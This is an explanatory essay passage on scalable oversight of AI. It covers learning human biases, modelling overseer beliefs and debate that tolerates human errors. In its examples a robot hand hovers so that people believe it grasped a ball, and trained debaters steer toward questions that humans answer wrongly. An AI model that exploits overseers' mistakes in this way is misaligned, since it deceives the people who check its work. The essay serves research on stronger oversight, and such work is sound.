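With an AI judge, a developer has one more option. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who holds a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with him, want him to win, and have concluded from his confident manner that he holds the better hand. She makes the same call in both cases, but her reasoning differs.

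A developer can look for such steps inside a language model, which isn't possible with a councillor. However, it is hard to tell what the model's internal quantities represent. For example, a quantity that rises whenever a plan mentions city staff could represent a value, a forecast, or only the words "city staff".

### Learning biases and values together

If a bias is known, an AI system can correct for it, and may even learn more from a biased person than from a rational one. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with a dangerous hole close to two rewards. A rational person walks away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the system can't tell from this which reward the person prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one, which shows the preference.

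Correcting for the wrong bias can do harm. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several sleepless nights. An AI system that knows people underestimate how long work takes will conclude that the student wanted to finish on time. If it instead assumes that people overvalue immediate pleasures, it may conclude that the student enjoys writing all night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

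Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the bias from data. Because any behaviour fits any reward function, they had to assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also had to assume either that the person is close to rational or that the system knows what the person wants in some of the tasks.

The researchers tested both versions on simulated people moving around a 14-by-14 grid in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and others were over- or underconfident about slipping into a bad square. A neural network learned how each person planned, then inferred what that person wanted. Each method's score was the share of the available reward that a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred goals.

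| What the method assumed | Average share of the available reward |
|---|---|
| The person is perfectly rational | 67% |
| The person is rational apart from random mistakes | 80% |
| The bias is unknown, but the person is close to rational | 85–86% |
| The bias is unknown, but the goals in some tasks are known | 90% |
| The bias is unknown, with no starting assumption of rationality | 3% or less |

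The last row is close to what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The method learned almost nothing useful without an assumption that ties behaviour to goals.

Shah and colleagues were unenthusiastic about their method because the neural network was a poor planner. When the simulated person was perfectly rational, an exact planning model recovered 98% of the reward and the learned models about 87%. The researchers thought this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. The full results are more favorable to learning. Across all the simulated people, the exact model averaged only 72%, because it did very badly with some of those who made random mistakes.

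The city can copy the version in which some of the goals are known. It could give overseers tables whose correct answer can be calculated, use their responses to learn how each overseer misreads results, and correct for that when they judge real proposals. This relies on the bias being the same in both tasks, which Shah and colleagues call a strong assumption. The Danish citizens' bias was clear for schools but not for roads, so a correction learned from one service may not work for another.

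### Modelling what the overseer believes

A more recent theory focuses on one source of error: the overseer may be wrong about what an AI system has done or proposed. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) starts from an experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand only hovered between the camera and the ball, and people approved because they thought it had grasped the ball. A developer who knew what they believed could count their approval in favor of grasping the ball rather than hovering in front of it.

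The theory describes each behaviour by its features, such as how much a plan improves health. It has four parts:

- a list of the features that matter to the overseer
- the true strength of each feature in each behaviour
- the strength that the overseer believes each feature to have
- any restrictions on how much the overseer could value each feature

The overseer's rating and the true value use the same weights but different strengths:

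*rating = sum of (weight × believed strength)*

*true value = sum of (weight × true strength)*

If the developer knows both sets of strengths, the ratings reveal the weights, and the weights give the true value. The elder-care plans make a small example. The overseer believes that the city plan scores 80 on health and 90 on independence, when the true scores are 70 and 80. The overseer is right about the contractor's plan, which scores 90 and 65. The developer doesn't know the weights, but the two ratings give two equations:

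*80 × health weight + 90 × independence weight = 84*

*90 × health weight + 65 × independence weight = 80*

The only solution is 0.6 and 0.4, which are the city's weights. Applying them to the true scores gives 74 for the city plan and 80 for the contractor's. A developer who assumed the overseer had read both plans correctly would put 70 and 80 into the first equation and get weights of about 0.35 and 0.74. That developer would conclude that the overseer cares twice as much about independence as about health, and train the adviser accordingly.

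Ambiguity remains if a change in the weights would alter the true value of some behaviour without altering any rating. Lang and Forré describe an evaluator who checks computer code and misses the only security hole in the samples. The ratings then contain no information about how the evaluator feels about security holes, so a reward function that favours security holes fits the ratings perfectly. Adding one sample in which the evaluator notices a hole removes the ambiguity, even though the evaluator still misses the first one.

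In general, Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the true strengths of every possible behaviour can be written as a weighted sum of strengths that the overseer believed in at some point. Overseers don't have to understand every plan, but they have to notice each feature that can occur, such as locked bedroom doors at night, in at least one plan, and the plans have to vary enough to separate it from the other features. Knowledge about the weights can sometimes resolve the ambiguity even when these conditions aren't met. For example, if the city knew that overseers' concern about locked doors always rises in fixed proportion to their concern for independence, it could work out one weight from the other.

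No developer knows exactly what an overseer believes, so Lang and Forré relax the requirement. One belief model covers another if it can reproduce every combination of true values and ratings that the other allows. Suppose the developer isn't sure whether an overseer thinks of health as one feature or as two, falls and infections. A model with two features covers both possibilities, provided that health is a fixed weighted sum of falls and infections, both in reality and in the overseer's beliefs. If the ratings leave no ambiguity in the larger model, the developer can use it to find the right values without knowing which of the smaller models is true. However, a larger model has at least as much ambiguity, so it usually needs more varied plans.

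Lang and Forré suggest building such a model with a large language model's internal representations as the features. A second version of the language model would imitate the overseer's beliefs, perhaps because a prompt tells it to think like a typical evaluator, or because it is an earlier, less capable copy. The developer would fit the weights to the overseer's ratings using the imitation's representations of the plans, then apply those weights to the capable model's representations. The method was untested when they proposed it, and they call the imitation the most speculative part. A model that writes like a councillor may not share the councillor's blind spots internally.

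The theory also brings back the earlier problem when the overseer is attached to the means. Suppose the developer adds "municipal" as a third feature and assumes that the overseer read both plans correctly. Weights of 0.6, 0.4 and 10 then produce the same ratings of 84 and 80, and the city plan is the right choice. The developer can't tell from the ratings whether the 10 points belong in the beliefs or in the weights, so the belief model has to come from other evidence, such as blind forecasts.

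### Tolerating errors instead of correcting them

All of these corrections require knowing where the overseer goes wrong. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) of AISI proposes a method for errors that nobody has located. He assumes only that people give wrong answers to at most a small share, ε (epsilon), of questions. An oversight procedure should stay safe whichever questions those are.

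The proposal builds on a form of debate that splits a large question into many small ones, of which people answer only a few. One AI system, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and another, Bob, tries to refute it. The proposal also lets Bob choose a rule that marks some of the questions people might have to answer, up to the share ε. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, Bob can replace the human answer with any answer he likes.

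Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely questions about the elder-care plans and ε is 1%, so Bob can mark ten. Alice argues that the city plan is safe. If her case depends on one overseer's answer that the night cover is adequate, Bob marks that question, reverses the answer and wins. If her case needs only a majority of 21 separate answers, all of which support her, Bob would have to reverse 11 and can't. With ideal debaters, Alice wins exactly when some argument for her side survives errors on a share ε of the questions. Irving is less sure what happens with real debaters, who have limited computing power.

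The share also depends on which questions one counts. Suppose 1% of the questions that officials answer in an ordinary year concern contractors, and attachment makes them get half of those wrong. Their overall error rate from this source is 0.5%, but it rises to 30% in the elder-care debate if 60% of the questions there concern contractors. Trained debaters might steer towards such questions, so Irving warns that a low error rate on ordinary questions does not establish safety. Developers can observe which questions trained debaters raise, but they would still have to assume that people answer nearly all of those correctly.

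Bob's rule would also be far too large to write down, because it covers every question that might arise. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob before the debate and asking the copy, each time from the same saved state, whether to mark a question. The developer can test the copy on sample questions to check that it doesn't mark too many. But the copy would need to have worked out much of Bob's strategy beforehand, and Irving doesn't know how to avoid that.

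In a comment on Irving's post, Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI alignment, asked how anyone would decide what ε should be. Irving wants assumptions about people that experiments can verify, but many of the questions that matter have no known answers against which to count the errors.

Dai added an analogy that suggests the method may be too strict. Suppose the question is whether a computer program ever stops running, and an oracle that always knows the answer replaces the humans. Only a tiny share of all possible programs are relevant to this one. If Bob can choose his rule after seeing the question, he can mark all of the relevant programs and stay within his limit, so Alice loses even when she is right, unless she can prove her claim without the oracle. Dai wasn't sure how relevant the analogy was. For elder care, it suggests that ε should be a share of the questions in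 this debate, since Bob could otherwise use up his limit marking the few that decide it.

Irving's reply explained how to set ε but did not address the analogy. He suggested that developers can sometimes get more accurate answers by spending more, such as on larger teams with more expertise and time. If they also know which questions to count, they can roughly estimate the error rate by comparing these answers with ordinary ones. Otherwise, they can raise ε until the procedure stops making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. He said this second option "isn't amazing", but he expected to need it for many safety settings that reduce what a system can do.

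The first option suits the city if the better answers come from people who can't see the provider's name. Suppose overseers answer 500 questions in the usual way, and blinded experts disagree with them on 15. The overseers' error rate is then about 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 5%, plus any errors the two groups share. A larger team from the same department would share the overseers' attachment, which would make the rate look too low.

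The second option sets ε by how many blocked plans the city can accept. If an ε of 3% blocks nearly every plan, the city will settle for 1%, and the guarantee will not hold for overseers who are wrong 3% of the time. Those overseers may still do better than with no tolerance, but the city shouldn't describe the result as safe against their errors.

Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, objected that a single share is too crude. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or manipulated, and some of these mistakes are close to random while others lean in a predictable direction. Irving's post allows for this, since it relies on other methods to handle errors whose location is known. The city can therefore subtract the bonus measured in its swap test and reserve the tolerance for errors it hasn't found. If the city doesn't correct for attachment to city services, that bias could use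 up all of ε, because it may affect every question that names the provider.
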